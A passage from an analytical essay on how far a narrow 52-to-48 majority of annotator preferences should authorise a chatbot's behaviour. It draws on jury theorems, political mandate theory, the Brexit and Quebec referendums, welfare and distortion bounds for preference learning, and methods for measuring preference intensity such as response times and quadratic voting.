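independent ones, which gives about 2.2 for the nine models. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, the best single model 71.8%, and independent voting would have given about 94%.

Human annotators probably differ from one another more than language models do, but with 1,000 of them, even a slight correlation greatly weakens the evidence from their votes. At ρ = 0.01, their votes carry as much information as 91 independent ones, and confidence in A falls from 83% to about 54%. A random sample can still show what the population thinks, but shared influences of this sort make the population's opinion weaker evidence of what is true.

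Shared evidence can also be misleading, and then p falls below one half. If a plausible but false news story leaves each voter only 49% likely to be right, a vote of 520 to 480 lowers the chance that A is correct to 17%. The encyclopedia entry describes the resulting trade-off. Analysts can make independence more believable by treating the shared influences as given, but voters will not be competent under some of those influences.

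The next assumption to check is that voters are equally competent. By the same derivation, a voter who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), so one person who is right 90% of the time counts as much as about 55 people who are right 51% of the time. One such expert who favoured B would outweigh the majority of 520 to 480. A given expert may not be that reliable, since the two MultiPref experts who judged each pair disagreed with each other half the time.

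Competence may also depend on which answer is correct. Suppose voters recognise A 60% of the time when A is correct, and recognise B 51% of the time when B is correct. A vote of 520 to 480 for A then favours B at odds of about 80,000 to 1. We would expect about 600 votes for A if A were correct and about 490 if B were correct, and 520 is much closer to 490. List proves more generally that with this kind of asymmetry, the absolute margin no longer determines how confident we should be in the majority's answer.

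A designer can look for both problems by mixing in questions with known answers, some where A is correct and some where B is. The designer can then estimate the two competences from the accuracy on each kind of question, and ρ from the pattern of shared mistakes. These estimates are reliable only to the extent that the known questions resemble the contested one.

Finally, there must be a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. According to the encyclopedia entry, this can be a logical or empirical fact, or a moral one if moral facts exist, but in politics the problem is often that the question is ambiguous. For example, in response to OpenAI's prompt about whether universal basic income would help the US economy, some people will predict its economic effects and others will say whether they want the policy. Coyne recommends splitting such annotation tasks into parts, which here would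 mean asking for the forecast and the preference separately.

### When the proportion matters after all

Most people feel that 52% should mean roughly the same thing in a group of 100 as in a group of 1,000. List (2003), in *What is special about the proportion?*, worked out what would have to be true for that feeling to be right. With the other assumptions in place, competence must fall as the number of voters n rises, and in exactly this way:

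p(n) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k/n))

for some positive constant k. Each voter's odds of being right are then e^(k/n). Raising them to the power of the absolute margin cancels n, and leaves e raised to k times the margin as a share of the vote. With k = 40, each of 100 voters is right about 60% of the time and each of 1,000 voters is right 51% of the time. A 52% majority then gives 83% confidence in both groups.

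Something a little like this could happen. List suggests that people may put in less effort when each vote matters less, and annotators on a huge project might do the same. But there is no particular reason for effort to follow that exact curve. If it did, competence would fall towards one half so quickly that the majority's chance of being right would no longer approach certainty as voters were added, and Condorcet's jury theorem would fail. Anyone who reads a percentage as a measure of reliability therefore has to give up the main reason for consulting large crowds about facts.

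### Clashes of interest

If five friends want ramen and four want tapas, nobody is mistaken. Each may know what they would enjoy, and there is no correct cuisine. Condorcet's formula doesn't apply because the competence p, the probability that a voter picks the correct answer, has no meaning here. Asking more people would only give a better estimate of how many prefer ramen.

Supplying a fact for the formula to use, such as which option produces more total benefit, doesn't help if people vote for what suits them, because they are not reporting on that fact. In the running example, each of the 520 gains 1 unit from A and each of the 480 would gain 3 from B. Everyone correctly votes for their own benefit, and A wins although B would produce nearly three times as much total benefit. In a larger vote with the same proportions, A would still win, and the formula would assign more confidence to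 that result.

The sampling and label-error calculations still apply to a clash of interests, because preferences can still be miscounted. The calculations can establish that 52% of people really do want A. On Coyne's account, annotators in such a case exercise authority rather than provide evidence, and how much a majority of that size may decide for everyone else is a moral question that more counting can't answer.

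## Deciding what a narrow majority authorises

Suppose better data confirm that 52% of a chatbot's users prefer feedback on their drafts that opens with the faults, and 48% prefer feedback that opens with the strengths. The developer could make faults-first the default and keep strengths-first as a setting. It could also remove the strengths-first option, or train its next model to be blunt about everything on the grounds that users have asked for bluntness. With each of these steps, the developer would be claiming more authority from the same vote. Political theorists have long disputed how much authority a winner may claim, mostly in writing about presidents.

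### What a vote tells the winner

Dahl (1988), in *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency*, takes his account of mandates from the political scientist Stanley Kelley. In Kelley's reconstruction, mandate theory holds that elections carry messages about policy that are plain enough for anyone to read and specific enough to follow. These messages can bind the winner, but only if they reflect voters' stable views and more than a bare majority agrees with them. The theory also holds that, except in emergencies, governments should not make major changes that voters have had no chance to consider.

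By those standards, a 52 to 48 split is not a policy mandate, although the theory sets no threshold for one. The prohibition matters just as much for the chatbot, because users who compared two ways of commenting on a draft have not considered whether it should be blunt about everything.

Dahl reduces the theory to four steps:

1. An election gives the winner legal authority.
2. It shows that more voters put the winner first than anyone else.
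3. It shows that a clear majority prefer the winner because of the winner's policies, and want those policies carried out.
4. Since a majority wants the policies, they should prevail when the president and Congress disagree.

Dahl accepts the first two steps. The third may be false, because a ballot records a first preference and not the reasons for it. The fourth depends on the third. His main example is Ronald Reagan, who won the presidency in 1980 with 50.9% of the vote. Reagan's running mate immediately claimed a mandate for peace and prosperity, among other things. But Kelley analysed the surveys and found that many Reagan voters cared more about removing Jimmy Carter, and that opinion had not shifted profoundly towards conservatism.

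Reagan finished almost 10 points ahead of Carter, a wider margin than his 50.9% suggests, because a third candidate took much of the remaining vote. But Dahl's point about reasons also applies to lopsided results. Kelley found that in the landslides of 1964 and 1972, no major policy was a reason for more than 21% of respondents to like the winner or his party, so neither president could have learned from a bigger margin what the voters wanted done.

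Kelley's answer was to use elections to choose the president and surveys to find out why voters made that choice. Dahl doubted that this would justify many presidents' claims to a mandate, because they make those claims long before anyone has analysed the surveys. A developer can avoid this delay by asking for reasons on the same screen as the vote. Suppose 300 of the 520 people who chose A are short of time and want the faults first, while the other 220 distrust praise from a chatbot. Then, as far as anyone knows, at most 220 of the 1,000 people support a general policy of bluntness.

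In Dahl's view, winning an election still gives a president the authority, right and opportunity to try to get policies adopted by constitutional means. The equivalent for response A would be to go first through the usual testing and review, where nobody could dismiss an objection by saying that the users had already decided.

### Trustees and delegates

Mandates might also come in degrees. In *The paradox of voting and the ethics of political representation*, Guerrero (2010) argues that representatives with a lot of support may act more like trustees, who do what they think best, while those with little should act more like delegates, who do what their constituents currently prefer. Guerrero calls the measure of support a "manifest normative mandate" and bases it on the percentage of all adults in the area who voted for the representative, so adults who don't vote reduce it.

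Arvan (2017), in *The Rationality of Voting and Duties of Elected Officials*, accepts the principle but measures support differently, for two reasons. First, support differs by issue. In 2015, about 47% of Americans approved of Barack Obama's performance as president, but fewer than 40% supported his aim of a nuclear deal with Iran. Second, support changes after the vote. Arvan concludes that an election gives a temporary mandate for a whole platform, and that repeated, independent opinion polls are a better guide to support for each policy after that. On this view, officials should defer more when their support falls.

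A 52 to 48 split is a problem for the view that representatives with high support may use their own judgment while those with low support should follow their constituents' instructions. Constituents who are this evenly divided on a question give almost no instruction. If a representative with low support simply follows the 52%, then a representative with 52% support must obey that majority while one with 80% support may overrule it, even though the public is just as divided on the question in both cases. If the representative with low support instead treats the split as no instruction, they have only their own judgment to go on, which low support was supposed to restrict.

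Arvan discusses a very similar case from late February 2016, when 48% of Americans approved of Obama's performance and 48% disapproved. Arvan infers that Obama was about equally justified in acting as a trustee and as a delegate, and so violated no duty by nominating a Supreme Court judge. This conclusion is sensible, but it only permits a choice and doesn't help to make it.

A chatbot has a weaker claim to act as a trustee than any narrowly elected politician, because nobody voted for it. The 52% of annotators who chose response A supported that response, not the system's authority to decide such matters. If 1,000 annotators represent 10 million users, those 520 amount to about one for every 19,000 users.

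In practice, Arvan's amendments suggest asking narrower questions. Suppose half of all drafts are computer code and half are personal writing. If 70% of users want the faults first for code and 34% want them first for personal writing, the overall figure is 52%. That figure gives a delegate almost no guidance, but the separate results show clear majorities in opposite directions.

Changes of mind also matter more when a majority is narrow. If one in ten of the 520 A supporters comes to prefer B after a month of blunt comments, and one in twenty of the 480 B supporters moves the other way, A's support falls to 492 and B has the majority.

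### Whether the margin should count

Many politicians reject the idea that a narrow win authorises less than a wide one. John F. Kennedy, who won with less than half of the popular vote, held that a margin of one vote would still be a mandate. After a close referendum in 2017, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, said it makes no difference whether a football team wins 1–0 or 5–0.

A serious argument for majority rule is that political equality requires it. If 520 people want A, 480 want B and B prevails, each B supporter's vote has counted for more than each A supporter's. Wodak (2023), in *The Democratic Imperative to Make Margins Matter*, describes equality as the most popular ground for majority rule and says the simplest is that the alternative is minority rule. The formal theorems for simple majority bear mainly on where to set a threshold.

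Wodak nevertheless wants margins to count, for the sake of majority rule. His example has two parties and eight districts of 10,000 voters each.

| | Votes in each of five districts | Votes in each of three districts | Share of all votes | Seats | Weighted votes in the legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5,002 | 100 | 31.6% | 5 | 2.53 |
| Blue | 4,998 | 9,900 | 68.4% | 3 | 5.47 |

Red controls the legislature with less than a third of the vote because it wins its districts narrowly and loses the others heavily. Under Wodak's proposal, the candidate with the most votes still wins each district, but each party's members together receive voting power in proportion to the party's total vote. They divide that power according to how much each member contributed to the party's winning margins. Each Red member would cast about half a vote and each Blue member about 1.8, so Blue would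 control the legislature.

Wodak's second argument is also about equality. When only winning matters, votes beyond those needed to win are wasted, and campaigns ignore people in safe districts. If the winner's power depends on the margin, every vote changes how much power the winner gets, wherever the voter lives.

Both arguments apply to training data. Suppose eight regional teams each collect 10,000 judgments and report only their majority's choice, and the developer adopts the response that most teams report. With Wodak's numbers, that response would be one that 68% of the annotators had rejected. Keeping the individual labels avoids this and wastes no annotator's vote.

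The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the equality argument is about which option should win when only one can, while Wodak is asking how much power should come with the win. It is therefore consistent to say that A should be the default but that its supporters should not also decide the tone of everything else.

Another proposal is to treat an election as revealing the position of the median voter, the person with half the electorate on either side, without whom neither side can form a majority. McDonald, Mendes and Budge argue for this view in *What Are Elections For?*, a study of 254 elections in 20 democracies. In the five countries with single-member districts, they found that only 10.9% of elections produced a majority government that a majority of voters had backed.

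Suppose people have positions on a bluntness scale from 0 to 10, and each votes for whichever response is closer, B at 2 or A at 8. If opinions cluster around the middle, a 52 to 48 vote for A puts the median just above 5, which supports a response slightly blunter than the midpoint rather than an 8. But if 480 people are at 2 and 520 are at 8, the median is 8, and following it offers the minority nothing. Both populations produce the same vote, so the designer would have to ask people for their positions to tell them apart.

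### How legislators and citizens read a result

Legislators sometimes behave as if an election had given them a mandate. Grossback, Peterson and Stimson (2005), in *Comparing Competing Theories on the Causes of Mandate Perceptions*, looked at the US Congress after the 20 national elections from 1960 to 1998. They calculated how often each member took the liberal side over the first year of a session. They counted a member as reacting to a mandate if the member began the year well away from that personal average, in the direction of the party with the better claim to have won the election.

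After Reagan's victory in 1980, 257 members of Congress reacted, but only 74 did after his much bigger win in 1984. Across all elections, about 40 more members reacted when the presidency changed parties, and 36 more when the favoured party gained about 45 extra seats. About 45 fewer reacted when the president had won less than half of the popular vote. With these factors held constant, a larger presidential margin did not increase the reaction. The researchers conclude that members respond to signs that the electorate has moved, and that a predictable landslide is not such a sign.

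Nine explanatory variables are a lot for 20 elections, and the measure has some odd results. For example, only 78 members reacted in 1964, which the same team had earlier classed as a mandate election. The study also explains what moves politicians who want to keep their seats, not what ought to move them. Even so, it identifies the change in support, which a single count leaves out. Support of 52% for A means something different if it was 35% last year than if it was 70%, so the old counts are worth keeping.

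Citizens care about the margin. *Conditional Legitimacy* (2019), by Sveinung Arnesen and three colleagues, presented Norwegians with referendum results on EU membership that varied in turnout, size of majority and winning side. The share who thought the government should follow the result ranged from about a quarter to nearly everyone (Arnesen, 2019, *How turnout, majority size and outcome affect whether citizens think the result of an EU referendum should be implemented*). At any level of turnout or support, people on the losing side were much less willing to have the government follow the result, and they needed a larger majority to accept it.

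Later experiments suggest that this holds outside Norway too. *Beyond the Ballot* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) found that margin and turnout affected legitimacy in seven European countries. *The Wiggle Room of Majority Rule* (Arnesen) reports a bias towards the status quo among 17,956 people in six countries. It takes more to make them accept a change they oppose than to make them accept not getting a change they want.

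These studies measure whether people would accept a result, not whether they should. They also all use EU membership, and few people will feel as strongly about a chatbot's opening sentence. The difference between winners and losers is still a good reason to decide what a narrow majority will authorise before anyone sees the count, because afterwards each side's idea of a sufficient majority will depend on whether it won.

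### The Brexit vote

On June 23, 2016, the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union by 17,410,742 votes to 16,141,241, or 51.9% to 48.1%, on a turnout of 72%. The result had no sampling error because it was a count of everyone who voted.

The result of the 2016 referendum had little legal force. The European Union Referendum Act 2015 set the question and the rules on who could vote, but attached no consequence to either answer. Parliament could have attached one, as it did in its 2011 law for a referendum on the voting system, which obliged ministers to bring in the new system if the public voted for it. In the *Miller* case of January 2017, the UK Supreme Court held that the 2016 vote had great political significance but did not by itself change the law, so ministers needed an Act of Parliament to begin withdrawal. Parliament passed one that March.

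The political promise was much stronger. The government told every household in a leaflet, "The Government will implement what you decide." That promise is the best argument for treating 51.9% as sufficient. Both sides campaigned on the understanding that the larger number would win, and a government that asked for 55% afterwards would have changed the rules once it knew who would benefit.

It is less clear what the promise covered. "Leave" could mean staying in the single market, staying in a customs union, or neither. In January 2019 the House of Commons rejected the government's withdrawal agreement by 432 votes to 202, and in March it rejected all eight alternatives it voted on. This is a severe form of Dahl's problem. If one Leave voter in 25 preferred membership to the final version of Brexit, and no Remain voter moved the other way, that version would have lost to membership by 50.2%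 to 49.8%. The vote authorised the government to pursue withdrawal, but it could not show that a majority supported any particular way of withdrawing.

Another difficulty is who could vote. Leave had the support of about 37% of registered voters, and less than that on Guerrero's measure, which counts all adults. Leave won by only 1.3 million votes, and most of the roughly 3 million citizens of other EU countries living in the UK could not vote. Kröger (2019), in *The Legitimacy of the Brexit Referendum*, argues for a franchise based partly on who had a stake in the decision. A chatbot developer faces the same question of who should have a say when its annotators come from one country and its users come from many.

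### Canada's "clear majority"

Quebec's sovereignty referendum in October 1995 was even closer, with 50.6% voting against and 49.4% for. About 54,000 votes separated the two sides, and turnout was above 93%. The federal government then asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether Quebec could legally secede unilaterally.

In *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998), the Supreme Court of Canada held that Quebec could not secede unilaterally. But if a clear majority of Quebecers voted to secede, on a clear question, the rest of Canada would have a duty to negotiate. The vote would authorise talks without letting Quebec dictate their outcome. The court called the clarity of a majority a "qualitative evaluation" and left it to elected politicians.

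Canada's Clarity Act of 2000 made the federal House of Commons responsible for deciding whether a province has clearly voted to secede. Before a referendum, the House considers whether the question is clear. The Act rules out a question that asks only for a mandate to negotiate, or that combines secession with other options such as an economic partnership with Canada. Quebec's 1995 question had mentioned an offer of partnership. After the vote, the House decides whether the majority is clear, taking into account its size, the turnout and anything else it considers relevant. The federal government may not negotiate secession unless the House finds that the majority is clear.

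Canada's Clarity Act names no percentage and leaves the federal House of Commons to judge whether a majority for secession is clear. One defence of this is that a fixed threshold of, say, 55% would pass a 55% vote on a confusing question but fail a 54% vote on a plain one. In the same year, Quebec's legislature passed its own law, under which 50% of the valid votes plus one is enough. The experiments on losing sides give Quebec's position some support, because most members of the federal House oppose secession and would be judging the size of a majority after losing to it.

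A designer could copy two features of the Canadian approach. The first is to treat a narrow win as the start of a process rather than a final decision, so that 52% for A leads to a trial or to talks with the people who want B. The second is to check the question before the vote and refuse a mandate from one that bundles several changes together. I would not copy the lack of a fixed threshold, since a developer that decides after the count whether a majority is clear can call it clear whenever it likes the result.

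### Annotators who do not know they are voting

Unlike voters in Britain and Quebec, annotators usually don't know what they are deciding. Someone who picks the better of two comments on a draft may think the task is quality control, and has no reason to suspect that the choice will set a default for millions of people. Ramelet (2020) argues in *Why Voting Does Not Imply Consenting* that even citizens who vote knowingly do not thereby consent to the outcome. The case for treating an annotator's click as authorisation is weaker still. Without further steps, 520 clicks for A are only evidence of what people like, and the developer remains responsible for acting on it.

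The annotation screen can easily state what the developer will do with the result, whom it will affect and for how long. The people who voted on principles for a chatbot in the Collective Constitutional AI experiment at least knew that they were helping to write its rules. People may also choose differently once they know this. For example, an annotator who likes blunt comments might hesitate to impose them on a nervous fourteen-year-old.

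Elections limit the damage from a doubtful mandate because voters can replace the government at the next one. Chatbot users have no scheduled vote and cannot vote the system out. However, a developer can repeat a poll far more often than a government can hold an election, and Arvan's reliance on polls would require it to do so.

When opinion is almost evenly divided, a chatbot that follows frequent polls can keep changing its manner even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose true support for A stays at 52%, and the developer polls a fresh random sample of 1,000 users every month. Each poll has about a 10% chance of putting B ahead, so over a year there is about a 70% chance that at least one will.

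One remedy is to switch only when a poll shows at least 53% for the other response. If true support for A is 52%, this rule leaves about a 1% chance of a mistaken switch to B within a year. If opinion really moves to 52% for B, each poll has about one chance in four of triggering the switch, so B's supporters will wait about four months on average. That delay gives A's supporters slightly more power than B's, which the equality argument counts against the remedy. The inequality matters little for a chatbot's opening sentence, and a user who can change the setting doesn't have to wait. But the remedy relies on being able to switch back, which is impossible if a developer has deleted the data behind B or a system has already changed the climate.

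## Measuring how strongly each side cares

A vote of 520 to 480 gives the same weight to someone who would hardly notice losing as to someone who would mind a great deal. Dahl raised this problem in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). If a minority wants something much more passionately than the majority wants the opposite, he asked, "Does the majority principle still make sense?" He doubted that anyone would defend majority rule in every situation. In one of his cases, a bare majority slightly prefers one option and a bare minority very strongly prefers the other.

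According to notes on the book at adambrown.info, Dahl saw no constitutional solution. He argued that neither judicial review nor the equal representation of states in the US Senate solves the problem, although people often say that the Constitution protects intense minorities. The Senate gives extra weight to people in small states, whether or not they care about the question at hand. A chatbot developer can at least ask each annotator how much they care, but the answers are hard to interpret.

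### The welfare calculation

In the running example, A yields 520 × 1, or 520 units, and B yields 480 × 3, or 1,440. If A's supporters gain a units each on average and B's supporters gain b, B yields more whenever 480b is greater than 520a, which means

b/a > 520/480 ≈ 1.083

Once B's supporters, who are the minority, care on average 8.3% more than A's, choosing B produces more welfare. The required difference grows quickly with the size of the majority.

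| Majority's share | Minority's average intensity at which welfare is tied (majority's = 1) |
|---|---|
| 52% | 1.08 |
| 55% | 1.22 |
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

A head count of 90 to 10 is decent evidence about welfare, because few minorities care nine times as much as the majority, but a count of 52 to 48 is very weak evidence. Total welfare depends on how much each side cares on average, so a few people with strong preferences can change the result. Suppose 520 people prefer response A and 480 prefer response B. If everyone gains 1 unit from their preferred response except for 21 B supporters who gain 3, B produces more welfare, by 522 units to 520.

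### Why comparisons cannot settle it

Even a large number of votes doesn't always reveal how strongly people care, although annotators pick their preferred response less consistently when they care less. Suppose each person has their own utility gap between responses A and B and chooses by the logistic formula that underlies the Bradley–Terry model. Someone who values A more than B by d units then picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Under this model, two very different populations can produce the same vote.

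| Population | Share of people | Utility gap (A minus B) | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100% | 0.08 | 52% |
| Divided | 70% | 1 | 73.1% |
| | 30% | −3.56 | 2.8% |

In the divided population, A also gets 52% of choices (0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 2.8%). But the average gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3.56, or about −0.37, so average welfare favours B. In the mild population, it favours A by 0.08. Even with a million more annotators, each making one anonymous choice between A and B, the designer could not tell which population they have.

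This happens because the logistic curve flattens at both ends. The B supporters care 3.56 times as much as the A supporters, but they pick their favourite 97% of the time, compared with 73% for the A supporters, so their votes understate how much they care. As Halpern and colleagues explain, average choices reliably identify the response with the higher welfare only if the chance of choosing it rises linearly with the utility gap. If people always picked the response they preferred, their choices would carry no information about intensity.

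One recent theorem seems to contradict this. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove that one comparison per person is enough to find a response with nearly the highest average utility. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and that the designer can ask about any combination of those features. They also scale each person's weights to the same overall size. Someone who cares a lot about bluntness must then care less about other things, so answers to other questions help show how much bluntness matters. This is useful when people differ in their priorities, but if B's supporters care more about everything, the scaling removes that difference before the analysis begins.

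### How much welfare a method can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much utility people could lose when comparisons can't identify the best response. Its measure, distortion, is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility people actually get, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means people may get half of the average utility that was possible.

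In their model each person's utility for a response, u, lies between 0 and 1, and the person prefers response x to response y with probability

σ(η(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The number η sets how reliably choices follow preferences. (Papers often call it β, but it has nothing to do with the strength of optimisation.) When each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

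D(η) = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is close to η/2 when η is large. Nash learning, whose target is a maximal lottery, achieves this limit exactly. Borda-style training, the standard method, can do worse. Its worst case is at most the square of D(η), and for large η it is at least about η, or twice the limit.

| η | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee, which Nash learning achieves | Upper limit for Borda-style training |
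|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable annotators make the problem worse, because someone who always picks their favourite reveals nothing about how much they like it.

The bound comes from cases where a minority cares intensely. In one example, η = 5 and one response in a long list is special. A tenth of people get 1 unit from the special response and nothing from the others. The remaining nine-tenths get about 0.044 from each of the others and nothing from the special one. Every comparison then splits 50 to 50, because the minority's near-certain votes for the special response offset the majority's slight lean against it. The special response is worth 0.10 on average and the others about 0.04, but the votes don't reveal which response is special. Any method will therefore usually miss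 it, and people get about 40% of what they could have had.

The proof for Nash learning is short. The curve σ is steepest at zero, and comparing it with two straight lines gives, for any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(η(u − v)) − ½ ≤ η(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η

Let u be what a person gets from the Nash policy and v what they get from the highest-welfare policy. No rival beats the Nash policy more than half the time, so the left side of the inequality is at least zero on average. The average of u is therefore at least 4ℓ times the average of v, and 1/(4ℓ) equals D(η). The proof for Borda-style training uses the inequality twice, which squares the limit.

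When A and B are the only options, Nash learning and Borda-style training both favour A. In the divided population, if nobody gains from the response they don't want, choosing A yields 0.70 units of utility per person and choosing B yields 1.07, a ratio of 1.53. Rescaling those utilities to run from 0 to 1 gives η = 3.56 and D(η) = 1.88.

Gölz and colleagues also found a much worse case for the standard method, in which the loss grows exponentially with η because most comparisons involve a popular response that the base model almost never gives. The penalty for moving away from the base model then prevents the trained model from adopting the popular response, which leaves a choice between two others that annotators seldom compared directly. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to this mismatch between the responses that annotators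 compare and those that the base model produces. It shows that when the two match, the standard method (with a cap on rewards) comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. A developer can approximate this match by sampling the responses for comparison from the model it is about to train.

Distortion may be much lower in real populations than in the worst case. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used people's ratings of four coffees. The researchers trained on one simulated comparison per person and measured welfare with ratings they had held back. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the group it served worst, so the best single policy for that group would have given its members 28% more welfare. The researchers' own method, which can serve groups differently, reduced this distortion to 1.08. Coffee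 is an easy test, though, because few people feel as strongly about it as they do about abortion.

### Asking people how much they care

Letting annotators mark a preference as strong or slight is the obvious way to get more information. Ge and colleagues model a strong preference as one whose utility gap exceeds a threshold. They prove that one graded answer per person reveals the whole distribution of preferences, again with every person's utilities scaled to the same size. Many preference datasets already contain these labels. The labels seem meaningful, because the ten people who repeated their comparisons after three days were less consistent on those they had first marked as slight.

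With a threshold of 2 units, all 480 B supporters in the running example would mark "strong" and all 520 A supporters "slight". The designer would learn that B's supporters care more, but not that they care three times as much.

People lose nothing by marking "strong", which is a weakness of this method. Suppose the designer counts a strong preference as 3 and a slight one as 1, and everyone finds out. Each A supporter can then triple their influence by marking "strong" instead of "slight". If they all do, A wins by 1,560 to 1,440, and the extra question has only penalised anyone who answered honestly.

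Reports of how strongly people care can be useful even when those people have an interest in the outcome. *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (2025) proves that with three or more voters, using such reports can sometimes raise welfare above what any rule based only on yes or no votes achieves. In the paper's example, a reform will probably bring each of two voters either a gain of 10 or a loss of 100, and a third voter a gain or loss of only 1. The voting rule can't take into account who cast which vote. If two of the three vote yes, there is almost a two-thirds chance that the objector would lose 100, so the best yes-or-no rule requires unanimity, which blocks the reform even when the objector would lose only 1. Knowing how much the objector would lose would help, provided that someone who would lose only 1 has no reason to exaggerate.

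A designer can also limit how far one person's exaggeration moves the result. Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Wojtowicz and colleagues, propose a learner called the Median-of-MLEs to handle annotators who manipulate their labels. It estimates each annotator's preferences separately and takes the median, which an extreme report can barely move. But the median also discards honest differences in intensity. With 520 people at +1 and 480 at −3, the median is +1 and A wins, as it would in a plain vote.

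### Linking one person's answers

Asking each annotator the A or B question twice, independently, can distinguish the mild population from the divided one, even though the vote is 52% in both. Annotators in the mild population would repeat their first answer about 50% of the time. In the divided population they would do so about 71% of the time, because the B supporters would hardly ever change their answer.

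People remember their answers, so it is better to ask about two different pairs that depend on the same value than to repeat the same one. Ge and colleagues prove that with two comparisons per person, a designer can recover the entire distribution of preferences, including how much people's utilities vary around the average. The designer can then pursue goals other than the highest average utility. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone 2 units of utility with one that gives half of people 3 and the rest 1. The averages are equal, but a designer who cares about inequality will prefer the first, and cannot distinguish the two using single anonymous comparisons.

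To infer how strongly people care from how consistently they answer, the developer must keep a code that links each person's answers, and many datasets lack one. This method is harder to game than a "strong" button because annotators don't report how strongly they feel, but those who know that consistency counts can still game it by answering consistently.

Another option is to ask people to choose the best of three responses. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that utilities follow a bell curve across the population and may be correlated, so that people who like one response tend to like another. It proves that pairwise choices cannot reveal these correlations but best-of-three choices can. For example, if every pair among three responses splits 50 to 50, each response is the favourite of a third of people when tastes for the three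 are unrelated, but when two are near-duplicates, the third is the favourite of about half. The paper reports that three-way data improved predictions of individual preferences on several real datasets.

However, this model is seriously limited for contested pairs because it assumes there is no intense minority. A bell curve is symmetric, so if 52% of people prefer A, the average must also favour A, whatever the data contain. Best-of-three questions also encourage tactical voting, in which people abandon a favourite that can't win and pick the better of the two leading responses.

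### Timing the choice

People tend to decide faster when they care more. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this to measure intensity without asking about it. They rely on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence builds up noisily inside a person's head. It drifts towards the preferred option at a speed v equal to the utility gap, and the person chooses when it reaches a threshold b on either side. The average decision time is

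(b/v) × (e^(2bv) − 1) / (e^(2bv) + 1)

which falls as v rises. If the threshold is set so that choices match the logistic formula above, and people in the mild population take 10 seconds on average, then A supporters in the divided population take 9.2 seconds and B supporters 5.3.

Echenique and colleagues count each choice as +1 or −1, multiply it by a weight that is larger for quicker choices, and take the mean. They prove that with enough data this gives the true average preference, even if each annotator makes only one anonymous choice. They estimate the threshold from the same response times. In theory, the method removes the distortion entirely.

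One test of the method used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The target was the average of preferences estimated separately for each person. Estimates from choices and response times together reached about 0.998 on a scale where 1 means an identical direction to the target, while those from choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The method worked, but it had little room to improve on choices alone.

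The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold. If B's supporters simply decide more hastily, the method will count their haste as strong feeling. The researchers discuss adjustments for differing thresholds and for the time people spend taking in the options, which is a larger problem with two long chatbot replies than with two sums of money. An annotator who knows about the timer can also click quickly to exaggerate a preference. Still, recording response times takes almost no effort, and a developer that doesn't record them cannot recover them later.

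### Giving people a budget of votes

People have less reason to exaggerate how much they care about one question if doing so leaves them with less influence on others. With storable votes, which the economist Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005, each person gets one vote on every question and a few bonus votes to use where they like. If seven people have one bonus vote each, a minority of three who all use theirs on the same question cast six votes. The majority of four cast five if only one of them uses a bonus vote, so the minority wins. If two of them do, the vote is tied at six each, and if three or more do, the minority loses.

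In laboratory experiments by Casella and colleagues, people did not work out the best strategy, but they cast more votes on the questions they cared about more, and their total payoffs came close to the theoretical prediction. In 2006 the researchers also asked students voting in elections at two Columbia University schools where they would have used one bonus vote. They estimated that where minority preferences were particularly intense, the minority would have had a 15% to 30% chance of winning at least one contest, and that if it won, there was an 85% to 95% chance that total welfare would have risen. The bonus votes were hypothetical, so the students had no reason to use them tactically.

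Quadratic voting gives each person a budget of credits and charges the square of the number of votes they cast on a question, so 1 vote costs 1 credit, 2 cost 4 and 3 cost 9. Each extra vote costs more than the last. A person who has the same chance of being decisive on every question does best by casting votes in proportion to how much they care about each.

Suppose the 1,000 people in the running example also vote on a second question, which matters 3 units to each A supporter and 1 unit to each B supporter. Everyone has 10 credits.

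| | Votes on A or B | Votes on the second question | Credits spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 520 A supporters | 1 | 3 | 1 + 9 |
| Each of 480 B supporters | 3 | 1 | 9 + 1 |

B wins by 1,440 votes to 520, which exactly matches the welfare totals. But if B supporters care 3 units about both questions and A supporters care 1 unit about both, everyone splits their credits evenly and A wins in the ratio of 520 to 480. Storable votes and quadratic voting with equal budgets both measure how much a question matters to someone compared with the other questions on the list, not compared with how much it matters to other people.

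Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives tried quadratic voting in April 2019 to prioritize 107 bills. Each of the caucus's 41 members had 100 tokens, enough for ten votes on one bill or five votes on each of four. An equal-pay bill came first with 60 votes. As few as six members could have produced that total by putting all their tokens on the bill, so anyone who runs such a vote should also publish the number of supporters.

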